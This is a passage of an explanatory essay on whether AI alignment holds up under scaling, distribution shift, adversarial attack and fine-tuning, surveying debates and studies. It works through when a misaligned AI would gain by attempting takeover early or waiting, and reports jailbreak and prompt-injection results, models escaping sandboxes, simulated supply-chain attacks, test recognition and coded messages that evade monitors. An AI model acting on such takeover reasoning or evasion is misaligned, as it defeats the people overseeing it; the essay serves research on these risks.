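Pope also denies that humans were trained in one environment and then deployed in another. Ancient and modern humans each learned from scratch in their own surroundings, so they resemble two training runs more than one model before and after deployment. He argues that to repeat what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training objective never mentions human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process that produced it, and let it run unsupervised.

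Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that being able to explain a case doesn't make it useless as a precedent. If it did, people would have to throw out most arguments from past cases. A reader of Pope's essay noted that humans made a second leap, when farming societies rapidly outgrew all others. The fact that humans had begun to pass on knowledge does not obviously explain the second leap.

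Pope's argument seems strong against using evolution to predict how suddenly AI will improve, which matters for step 6. It is weaker against steps 2 and 3, which require only that a system gains new options and that its training left its aims unsettled. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, rebuilds the original argument on this basis. Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and points instead to what people did after their brains had stopped changing much. They generated ideas, kept the coherent ones, and built on them, going from stone tools to nuclear weapons. They thereby created a distribution shift for themselves, because they now faced choices their ancestors never had, such as whether to hunt or play video games.

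Byrnes replaces the analogy with a story about Ev, a demigod who designed human drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in Africa, and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, social media, and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Some writers think she should be fairly pleased, because people still have children and may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that this depends on what she wanted, which the story doesn't specify. The lesson is only that she would be surprised and AI developers should expect surprises too.

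Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that no public model could yet learn in this open-ended way to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures. But a computer can check a proof, and Byrnes was most concerned with fields such as law or military strategy, where a system would need good judgment of its own.

Ev also left humans alone for the whole period, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* therefore compares training with dog breeding instead, where people notice unwanted behaviour and select against it. It adds that training instils complex concepts in a neural network far better than breeding does in dogs. A model is therefore more likely to be able to represent what its developers want, but it must also have that as its goal.

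### Whether alignment generalizes further

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues the reverse of Soares's claim. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, so a system's grasp of values should extend further than its skills. For example, a reward model is often just a small network or a single layer on top of a large language model, and it takes little effort to train. Similarly, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it is bad, while uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to deal with.

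Byrnes illustrates the same idea with the example that someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that neither the people nor the AI can do yet.

This is a good reply to the fear that capable systems will not understand human values. Soares does not rely on that fear, and says in advance that good answers to moral questions are little evidence either way. Jailbreak research has found the same gap between understanding and action on a small scale, with some models detecting that a request is harmful and complying anyway. Assuming the worst when in doubt also works only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that a policy can find if it optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint and is much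 more powerful, as it typically is, which is a failure of robustness to relative scale.

A newer version of Soares's argument doesn't rely on evolution. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, starts from the fact that training environments never work quite as their designers think. General ability survives such mistakes because it helps with almost any task. If developers accidentally trained a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data, it would still learn something. Good values are much more specific, so the same kinds of mistakes can prevent a model from learning them. For example, if raters reward agreeableness over sincerity, a sincere model doesn't get the best score.

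Capable systems also correct their own errors of skill. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with 2. When this error spoils its simulation of a suspension bridge, it can trace the mistake and stop relying on the rule. Now suppose it has learned to be nice but also to want people to depend on it. It may notice this desire, but it will judge the desire by its current values, and no failed simulation will show that the desire is wrong. It might want to be what its trainers intended, but only if they had already instilled that wish.

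This explains why small flaws in a system's aims might persist. It doesn't explain why they should grow into large ones, and for that the argument needs step 2. Suppose a system scores each option at

$$0.95\,a+0.05\,b ,$$

where *a* is how well the option serves the intended aim and *b* how well it serves the flaw. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | *a* | *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 10 | 5 | 9.75 |
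| Flattery | 5 | 10 | 5.25 |
| New option that serves only the flaw | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| New option that serves only the intended aim | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |

In training the system has only the first two options, and it helps honestly. If it then discovers the third, it takes that one, although its aims have not changed. If it also discovers the fourth, it takes that instead, and the flaw does little damage. A small flaw becomes serious when new options serve it much better than they serve the intended aim. That could easily happen if the intended aim has a natural limit. For example, a tax form can't be improved once it is correct, but there may be no limit on how dependent people can become. Whether most flaws are like this is an open question, and it matters more to the outcome than whether flaws correct themselves.

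### Before and After

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone (*IABIED Book Review*). Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrases one of its main premises as the claim that knowing how a mind was trained tells you little about what it will want outside the training context. Stated that broadly, the premise seems to apply to future generations of humans too. Byrnes observes that people cannot predict what their descendants will choose and are generally happy to entrust the future to them anyway.

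The book most emphasizes the gap between Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and After, when it could succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only Before, but the methods have to work After. Its online supplement compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. One could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town, but abusing mock power in front of neighbours who can still throw him out is very different from ordering the army to intimidate parliament.

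The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks this picture is too binary. In *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he expects a long series of models whose abilities and responsibilities grow gradually. In the analogy, there would be many Bobs. The early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and one may become the real mayor of a town before any of them runs a country. If their aims were getting worse, people would see larger and larger failures. Barak doubts that every Bob could hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Humanity might still ignore the failures, but it would have missed many chances rather than one.

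Yudkowsky replied in the discussion that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because at some point developers still move from failures they can learn from to failures that kill them. Another participant accepted this but argued that a difference between settings matters only if it affects the thing in question, just as a machine built in America usually still works in Australia.

There is a specific reason to think this difference matters. An AI that could not succeed at a takeover has little to gain from attempting one, so its good behaviour Before is weak evidence of how it would behave once it could succeed. This is the strongest part of the book's case, and it does not depend on the evolutionary analogy. But it applies only to systems that already have the wrong aims and understand their situation, so it is not evidence that such systems are likely.

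The speed of progress matters too. A commenter on *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's case, asks whether its conclusion would change if people had three years to work with near-human systems before superintelligence arrived. The commenter thinks that much time would make the chance of a takeover much harder to judge.

Defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* say that current alignment work is insufficient for superintelligence, which is a weaker claim than calling it irrelevant. The philosopher William MacAskill, responding to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), asks how anyone can be so confident even of that, when researchers will have help from near-human AI systems and possibly extra time. He puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1% to 10%, which is far below the book's near-certainty but still very high.

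### Testing before the stronger system exists

Nobody can run the decisive test of robustness to scaling up, but several weaker tests are possible. The easiest is Garrabrant's thought experiment about maximization. It can expose bad designs, but a design that passes may still be bad, because the people running the thought experiment may overlook something a smarter system would find.

Pope proposes testing whether alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, still work after capability advances that have already happened, such as a better architecture. Pope lists eight techniques and eleven advances, which makes 88 pairs, and expects no catastrophic failures except in methods that depend on a model's internal structure, which a new architecture may disrupt. The test takes few resources and is informative about ordinary progress. But the listed advances are modest and mostly make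 training more efficient, so a technique that still works after all of them might fail in a system that learns on its own.

Robustness to relative scale is easier to test, because developers can create a large capability gap today by pairing a strong model with a weak checker. They can keep the checker fixed, make the model steadily stronger, and record when bad plans begin to pass the check. To apply the result to future systems, they have to assume that the ratio of the model's capability to the checker's matters more than the absolute level of either.

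Developers can also extrapolate from a series of models. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, according to a passage that Pope quotes. A company could do the same for alignment by keeping its alignment method the same across models, measuring misconduct in small ones, and publishing a forecast for the largest before training it. If such forecasts kept failing within the range that people can check, nobody should trust them beyond that range.

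Suppose that across five models, each with ten times the computing power of the last, the rate of serious misconduct falls from 8% to 4%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. If the trend continues, the next model's rate will be 0.25%. This trend is good evidence against the worry that the alignment method breaks down a little more with each increase in scale. But the same figures would result either if the models' aims were improving or if models with bad aims were getting better at recognising when misconduct would not serve those aims. If both explanations predict the figures equally well, the figures don't change the odds between them.

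Barak's point about hiding can partly separate the two explanations. Suppose each generation with hidden bad aims has a 20% chance of revealing them. The chance that ten generations in a row all avoid doing so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten generations without such a slip would multiply the odds of good aims over hidden bad ones by about nine. But this assumes that the slips are independent, that people recognise them, and that developers don't respond to each one by training the next model to hide better. One participant in the discussion would be more hopeful if companies first got failures close to zero on tasks that current models can handle, such as never deleting a whole codebase. Another warned that researchers with that goal would treat any fall in the failure rate as progress.

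Extrapolation also assumes that the next system belongs to the same series. Barak does not believe an alignment technique could work one day and fail completely after one more short training run, as happens in the book's story. Byrnes thinks the important change may come from a new training approach. Barak accepts that this is possible and says people should then expect superintelligence later.

The remaining option is to simulate an opportunity to take over and see what the system does. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* objects that current models probably recognise tests, and that future ones are unlikely to be mistaken about whether they could really take over. The book's supplement adds that to trust such a simulation, developers need a theory of how the system's thinking would change if the opportunity were real, and they can't test that theory in advance either. Engineers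 sometimes get a space probe right the first time, but they understand probes much better than anyone understands a large model.

Smaller but real opportunities, like Bob's term as mayor, avoid the problem of pretence. How informative they are depends on whether a system with bad aims would act early or wait. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *p*′ its chance if it waits, and *s* the chance that its aims survive until then, in itself or in a successor. It does better to act now if

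$$p \;>\; s\,p' .$$

Suppose a model with bad aims has a 10% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 95% chance if it acts later. If its aims have a 70% chance of surviving until then, it should wait, because waiting gives it about a 67% chance of success (0.7 × 0.95). If developers retrain so often that its aims have only a 5% chance of surviving, waiting gives it less than a 5% chance of success, so it should act now, even though it will probably fail. People would then get the kind of warning that Barak expects. If bad aims pass easily from one generation of models to the next, people may get no warning.

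## Whether larger models are more robust in the other senses

Some people expect larger models to become less fragile without much extra effort. Others think the weaknesses of current models suggest that more powerful ones will be worse. Both predictions use a trend as their bridge premise, but the trend may differ between senses of robustness. For example, adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift are only loosely related, so improvement in one is weak evidence of improvement in the other.

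A new model usually has more weights than its predecessor, but it has also had newer training, may spend more computation on each answer, and may come with new filters. A comparison between two products mixes the effects of all these changes, so researchers have to hold the others fixed to isolate the effect of size.

### Size and adversarial inputs

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), published by FAR.AI, reported some of the first systematic measurements. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models that differ in size but share the same training data, and turned the models into classifiers for simple tasks such as spotting spam. An attack program then added ten tokens (short pieces of text) to each input. Larger models tended to resist the attack better, but chance differences in training could outweigh the benefit of doubling a model's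 size, and sometimes even of increasing it tenfold.

The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covered Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The results depended on the task. On film reviews, an attack guided by the model's own weights nearly always succeeded against the smallest Pythia model, but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among Qwen2.5 chat models that had to refuse harmful requests, resistance to attack rose steadily with size, but these models had already had safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the trend.

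*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attack needs. It compared the weight-guided attack with a much simpler one that puts the request into ready-made templates, such as role-play or an encoding. The table gives the success rate within ten steps and the average computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests.

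| Qwen2.5 chat model | Weight-guided attack: success | Computation | Templates: success | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 99% | 20 | 99% | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 174 | 98% | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 400 | 94% | 23 |

Part of the 20-fold rise for the weight-guided attack is automatic, because every step runs the target model and a larger model takes more computation. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists more. But attackers can choose their method, and the templates still worked 94% of the time, so the largest model was hardly safer than the smallest against an attacker who only wants an answer.

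Tests of commercial models point the same way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The paper reports that GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scored better on tests of ability, but was not proportionally more robust. Using attacks from the contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (*R*² = 0.097). Davies recalled that people had once expected smarter models to understand the situation well enough to refuse.

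Greater ability can make new attacks possible. Some attackers fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, and Howe and colleagues cite evidence that this often works better on larger models, which are better at learning from examples in the prompt. Similarly, a model that can't read Base64 is safe from harmful requests encoded in it. These cases somewhat support the prediction that fragility will grow, but only for attacks that depend on a skill the smaller model lacks.

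### Training and defences at a fixed size

Changes in training can matter far more than changes in size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four versions of the open model Tulu 3, all with 8 billion weights, taken from successive stages of its training.

| Stage | Success of templates | Success of an attacking model that rewords the request |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training as an assistant | 100% | 100% |
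| After training on example answers | 50% | 42% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 67% | 75% |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 90% | 79% |

The later stages, which were meant to make the model more useful, undid much of the protection from the second stage. The success rate of the templates varied by 40 percentage points across the last three versions, compared with 5 points between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

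Even training for safety can have mixed effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. The attack success rate fell from 98% to 75% for the rewording attack and hardly changed for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the weight-guided attack. They suggest the results differed because the safety training used natural-language prompts, while the weight-guided attack finds strings that look nothing like them.

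Size does seem to help models learn from adversarial training. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger classifiers needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example takes more computation to process. Larger classifiers also generalized better to a slightly different attack. After training against adversarial strings at the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness when the string appeared nine-tenths of the way through, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the beginning.

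Howe and colleagues then examined whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both use more computation. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by less than doubling its own, so attackers had the advantage. That advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it. This is the best quantitative case for the view that scale will fix adversarial robustness, but it is a long extrapolation from classifiers, and the attacker uses the same method that the defender trained against.

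Deliberate defence also seems to explain the 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to jailbreak a leading system. The UK AI Security Institute links such progress to safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations, and greater effort to find and fix weaknesses. Anyone who extends this trend to future models assumes that companies will keep investing in defences against the same kinds of harm.

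### More computation at answer time

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can let it write more of them without changing its weights. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied how longer reasoning affects robustness to attacks in two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one test, they gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42. As the model reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero, even though the model had not been trained against the attack.

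Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. Attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. This is a real gain, though a person can still make 23 attempts in an afternoon.

Extra reasoning did not help much when the rule was unclear. The attacking program typically took a request for help with some misuse, removed any sign of bad intent, and asked for general information on the same subject. Whether an answer then breaks the rules is debatable, and a model can't settle that by thinking for longer.

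*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of the instructions planted in its input to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed.

However, the benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues counted what the models wrote in their reasoning as well as in their answers. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that *L* tokens reveal something is at least

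$$1-(1-p)^{L}.$$

If *p* is one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one experiment, the share of cases in which a model's reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A leaked password does harm wherever it appears, but an instruction the model mentions in its reasoning and then ignores may do none.

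Reasoning also helped less against doctored images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a version of o1 that accepts images still failed on 39% of one set of them at the highest level of reasoning shown, down from 46%. They propose that extra computation helps mainly when a model is already robust enough to make sense of the attacked input. To test this, they told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then measured the probability each model gave to the reply the attacker wanted. The instruction made that reply much less probable for a model with extensive adversarial training, but more probable for a model with none. A reasoning model with 20 billion weights likewise gained little from longer reasoning until they hardened the part that processes images.

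So computation at answer time can multiply the robustness a model already has, but it seems a poor substitute for robustness the model lacks. Extending OpenAI's results to other kinds of input is therefore also risky.

### Superhuman play at Go

The board game Go is an unusually clear test of whether high average ability brings worst-case robustness. The best programs are far stronger than any human, the rules allow only a limited set of moves, and nobody disputes who has won. The programs train by playing against an opponent, so one might expect training to have exposed and corrected their weaknesses.

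Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could only make legal moves, but during training it could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond. Its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. When KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72% of the time. The adversary nevertheless lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned to beat KataGo with the same strategy.

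Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | Result against known attacks | Result against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training | The original adversary never won | A retrained version won up to 92% of games, using 8% of the defence's computation |
| Nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo trained against each other in turn | KataGo beat nearly all earlier adversaries | A new adversary won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defended program's computation |
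| A different type of neural network | Not designed against any known attack | The same kind of trick still worked |

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, an adversary's win rate fell to 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. But most of the successful new attacks were such slight variations on the ring that a human who understood the original would have had no trouble with them. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

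This is strong evidence against the claim that superhuman average performance is enough for worst-case robustness. It does not support the claim that stronger programs are more fragile, since nobody showed that weaker versions of KataGo were harder to exploit. It also concerns programs that play on their own, whereas a company that runs a chat model can add filters, ban suspicious users and repair weaknesses between attacks.

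### Graders and unfamiliar text

How size affects robustness to optimization pressure depends on whether the grader or the model being trained grows. In their 2022 experiments on reward models, Gao and colleagues found that larger graders allowed true reward to climb higher before it fell. When they enlarged the model being trained from 1.2 to 6 billion weights, it did not exploit the grader noticeably more. That is mildly reassuring about robustness to relative scale, but both models were small by current standards and probably couldn't reason about the grader. Size has not made graders safe against deliberate attack, since the attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained usually fooled even a reward model with 340 billion weights.

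For distribution shift, the average error usually falls as models grow, but it can fall faster for some kinds of text than for others. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three datasets, with training computation *F* ranging from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a baseline by fitting

$$\frac{E_{\text{other}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)}=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}.$$

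Here *γ* sets the initial gap. If Δ*β* is negative, the gap narrows with scale, and if it is positive, the gap widens.

On exam questions, gaps between academic subjects narrowed as models grew. With one dataset, the smallest models did 29% worse on the humanities than on science and mathematics, and the largest came within 5%. But among varieties of English, the gap with American English narrowed only for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. On one dataset, the smallest models' results for Nigerian and Singaporean English were within one percentage point of each other, while the largest models did about 5% worse on Nigerian English than on American English and 2% worse on Singaporean English. The varieties that improved fastest tended to come from places with more English speakers online, which fits the earlier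 finding that CLIP's robustness came from varied training images.

A model can become more robust, in the sense of a smaller drop in performance, even as the relative gap widens. Suppose the error on American English falls from 2.00 to 1.00 and the error on another variety falls from 2.20 to 1.15. The second error goes from 10% larger than the first to 15% larger, but the difference between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. A developer who tolerates a fixed difference in error would say that robustness had improved, while speakers of the other variety could fairly complain that they were falling further behind. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, so the trends may not continue.

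### Conduct from one generation to the next

Held and colleagues also gave their models questions that Anthropic researchers had written to detect risky tendencies. Tendencies related to capability and influence became more common with scale, but adversarial ones did not. These models had no safety training, so the result reflects only size and data. The models people use have had extensive further training, and the differences between generations of those models are much larger.

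Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate a model from everything outside it. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the next Mythos model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models. If it still misbehaved 39% of the time when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to reach an overall rate of 3.1%. That is conceivable, given how often a pre-release version considered the possibility in a different test. But Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, so recognizing tests is probably not the whole explanation.

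By contrast, UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because companies change their training methods between releases. Together, the comparisons suggest that conduct does not consistently improve or worsen as models become more capable.

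Another question is whether the remaining errors look more like the pursuit of a wrong aim or more like confusion. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and others working with Anthropic had models attempt the same tasks many times. They split the error into *bias*, the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes, and defined

$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}.$$

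Incoherence ranges from 0, for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, for a model whose errors scatter evenly around the right answer. Errors became more random the longer models reasoned. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but at least as random on the hardest tasks.

This is some evidence against the view that models fail more purposefully as they get larger. But most of the tasks had a right answer and gave a model with a wrong aim little to gain. Random errors can also cause serious accidents, though a model that makes them is less likely to evade correction than one that steadily pursues a wrong aim.

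Oversight may weaken even while conduct improves. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack if its defences don't keep up, for instance when the attacker and the system converse in a code that a weaker monitoring program can't read. In December 2026, the institute also found that models are becoming harder to monitor. A fall in observed misconduct is therefore evidence of better conduct only if the monitors would still have caught the misconduct.

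## Robustness of values under fine-tuning

Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can train it further. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which customers supply the data and the company runs the training. Let *M*(*D*, *k*) be the model *M* after *k* further training steps on the data *D*, and let *L* measure how much of some property it has lost. The property survives fine-tuning, within the tolerance *τ*, if

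$$L\big(M(D,k)\big)\;\le\;\tau\quad\text{for every } D \text{ in a stated collection and every } k \text{ up to } K .$$

The limit *K* matters because, with enough training, one could overwrite nearly everything the model ever learned.

### Who trains the model, and what should survive

| Who trains the model | Example | Should the property survive? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | Trains it to comply with requests it used to refuse | Yes |
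| A customer | Trains it to summarise conversations, and its refusals weaken as a side effect | Yes |
| The developer | Trains it to stop misleading users | No, if the property is the fault that needs correcting |

The formula doesn't account for who is training the model or why. A method that makes all training less effective would therefore score well on this measure, even though it would badly hinder a developer trying to correct a serious fault.

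A claim of robustness also needs to state which property is supposed to survive fine-tuning. It may be a habit of refusing harmful requests, or ignorance of a subject such as dangerous biology after *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove that knowledge. It may also be the model's broad values, which affect how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model that loses its refusals can still give honest tax advice, and one that regains dangerous knowledge may still decline to share it.

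Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change a model's weights is strictly more powerful than one who can change only its inputs, because the first attacker can change both. Robustness to weight changes is also harder to test. The evaluator has to search a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space, with more settings to get wrong, so a failed attack may only mean that the evaluator tuned it badly.

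### Safeguards in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that several weaknesses share a cause, which is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

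To see why this is fragile, split a harmful answer into its opening *h*₁ and the rest, *h*₂. The probability of the whole answer to a prompt *x* is

$$P(h_1,h_2\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\,P(h_2\mid x,h_1).$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model starts a harmful answer from 0.8 to 0.001, but leaves the probability that it finishes the answer once started at 0.9. The model then gives the full harmful answer 0.09% of the time instead of 72%, which looks excellent in a test. But anyone who gets it past the opening will still get the rest 90% of the time.

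Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed much more over the first few tokens than later, probably because safety training rarely covers the later tokens. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts to explain a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning would penalise harmful openings, but a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom produces them.

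Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the early tokens most, and it raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. If shallowness is the cause, deeper training should help, so the researchers trained the Llama model to stop and refuse even after starting a harmful answer.

| Attack on the Llama 2 chat model | Success before | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
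| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimized string to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Sampling many answers under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The deeper-trained model also lost fewer refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke down its refusals, although less thoroughly in several cases. Shallow training therefore seems to be a cause of weakness to both prompts and fine-tuning, but not the whole cause of either.

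The effect of fine-tuning on harmless data varied by task and model. Teaching the Llama model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, while teaching it school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. A Gemma model stayed below 3% on both tasks. When Qi and colleagues limited how much training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer, the Llama model's rate after summarisation training was 3.2%, and it summarised almost as well. The same limit cut the success rate of fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. A company can impose this limit on its own fine-tuning service, but anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune without it.

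*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current language models as shallow. However, *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when researchers insert the formatting that normally marks the start of the assistant's turn into a harmful answer, the model's internal state registers the harm more clearly the longer the answer has gone on. This fits the earlier finding that some jailbroken models detect harm while complying.

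### Return to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a different explanation, based on quantities of data. *Pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, uses vastly more text than the safety training that follows. Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program for compressing data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it briefly. They consider pretraining data of size *N*₁, alignment data of size *N*₂, and a small amount of new data that disturbs the model. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which the model's fit to the first two gets worse, their theorem says that, up to constant factors,

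$$N_1\,\Delta_1\;\approx\;N_2\,\Delta_2 .$$

With 100,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this tendency *elasticity* and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theorem's main stated limitation is that it assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. It also assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together. In practice a model sees them one after another, and the order may well matter.

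*Language Models Resist Alignment* reports two tests of whether fine-tuned models tend to revert to their earlier behaviour. In the first, researchers saved versions of Llama models at successive points in a round of fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and later versions to imitate earlier ones. Training later versions to imitate earlier ones gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In the second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but ended up less safe than those with less. This lower end point is more striking than a faster drop, which the safer starting point would explain. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest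 model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples. It claims that a model reverts most when trained on examples whose target answers differ most from the model's own predictions. If so, a company could screen a customer's data for such examples.

A pretrained model continues all sorts of text, some of it harmful. A fine-tuned model that returns to that behaviour loses its habit of refusal, but there is no obvious reason why it should also gain an aim of its own. Ji and colleagues' account therefore explains lost safeguards better than it explains bad values.

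### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Some fine-tuning affects conduct broadly. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. In their tests, the same code did not have this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on what the answers implied about the assistant that wrote them.

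Betley and others also compared this model with one they had jailbroken by fine-tuning it to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model accepted far more harmful requests but showed little of the broad misconduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study at OpenAI, provides similar evidence from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. This version scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on bad advice made both it and the ordinary version broadly misaligned, to about the same degree.

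A model can therefore lack refusals without having broadly bad values, and refusal training gave little protection against acquiring such values. Tests that use only harmful requests would miss the difference, because emergent misalignment appears in answers to unrelated, harmless questions, as *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) notes.

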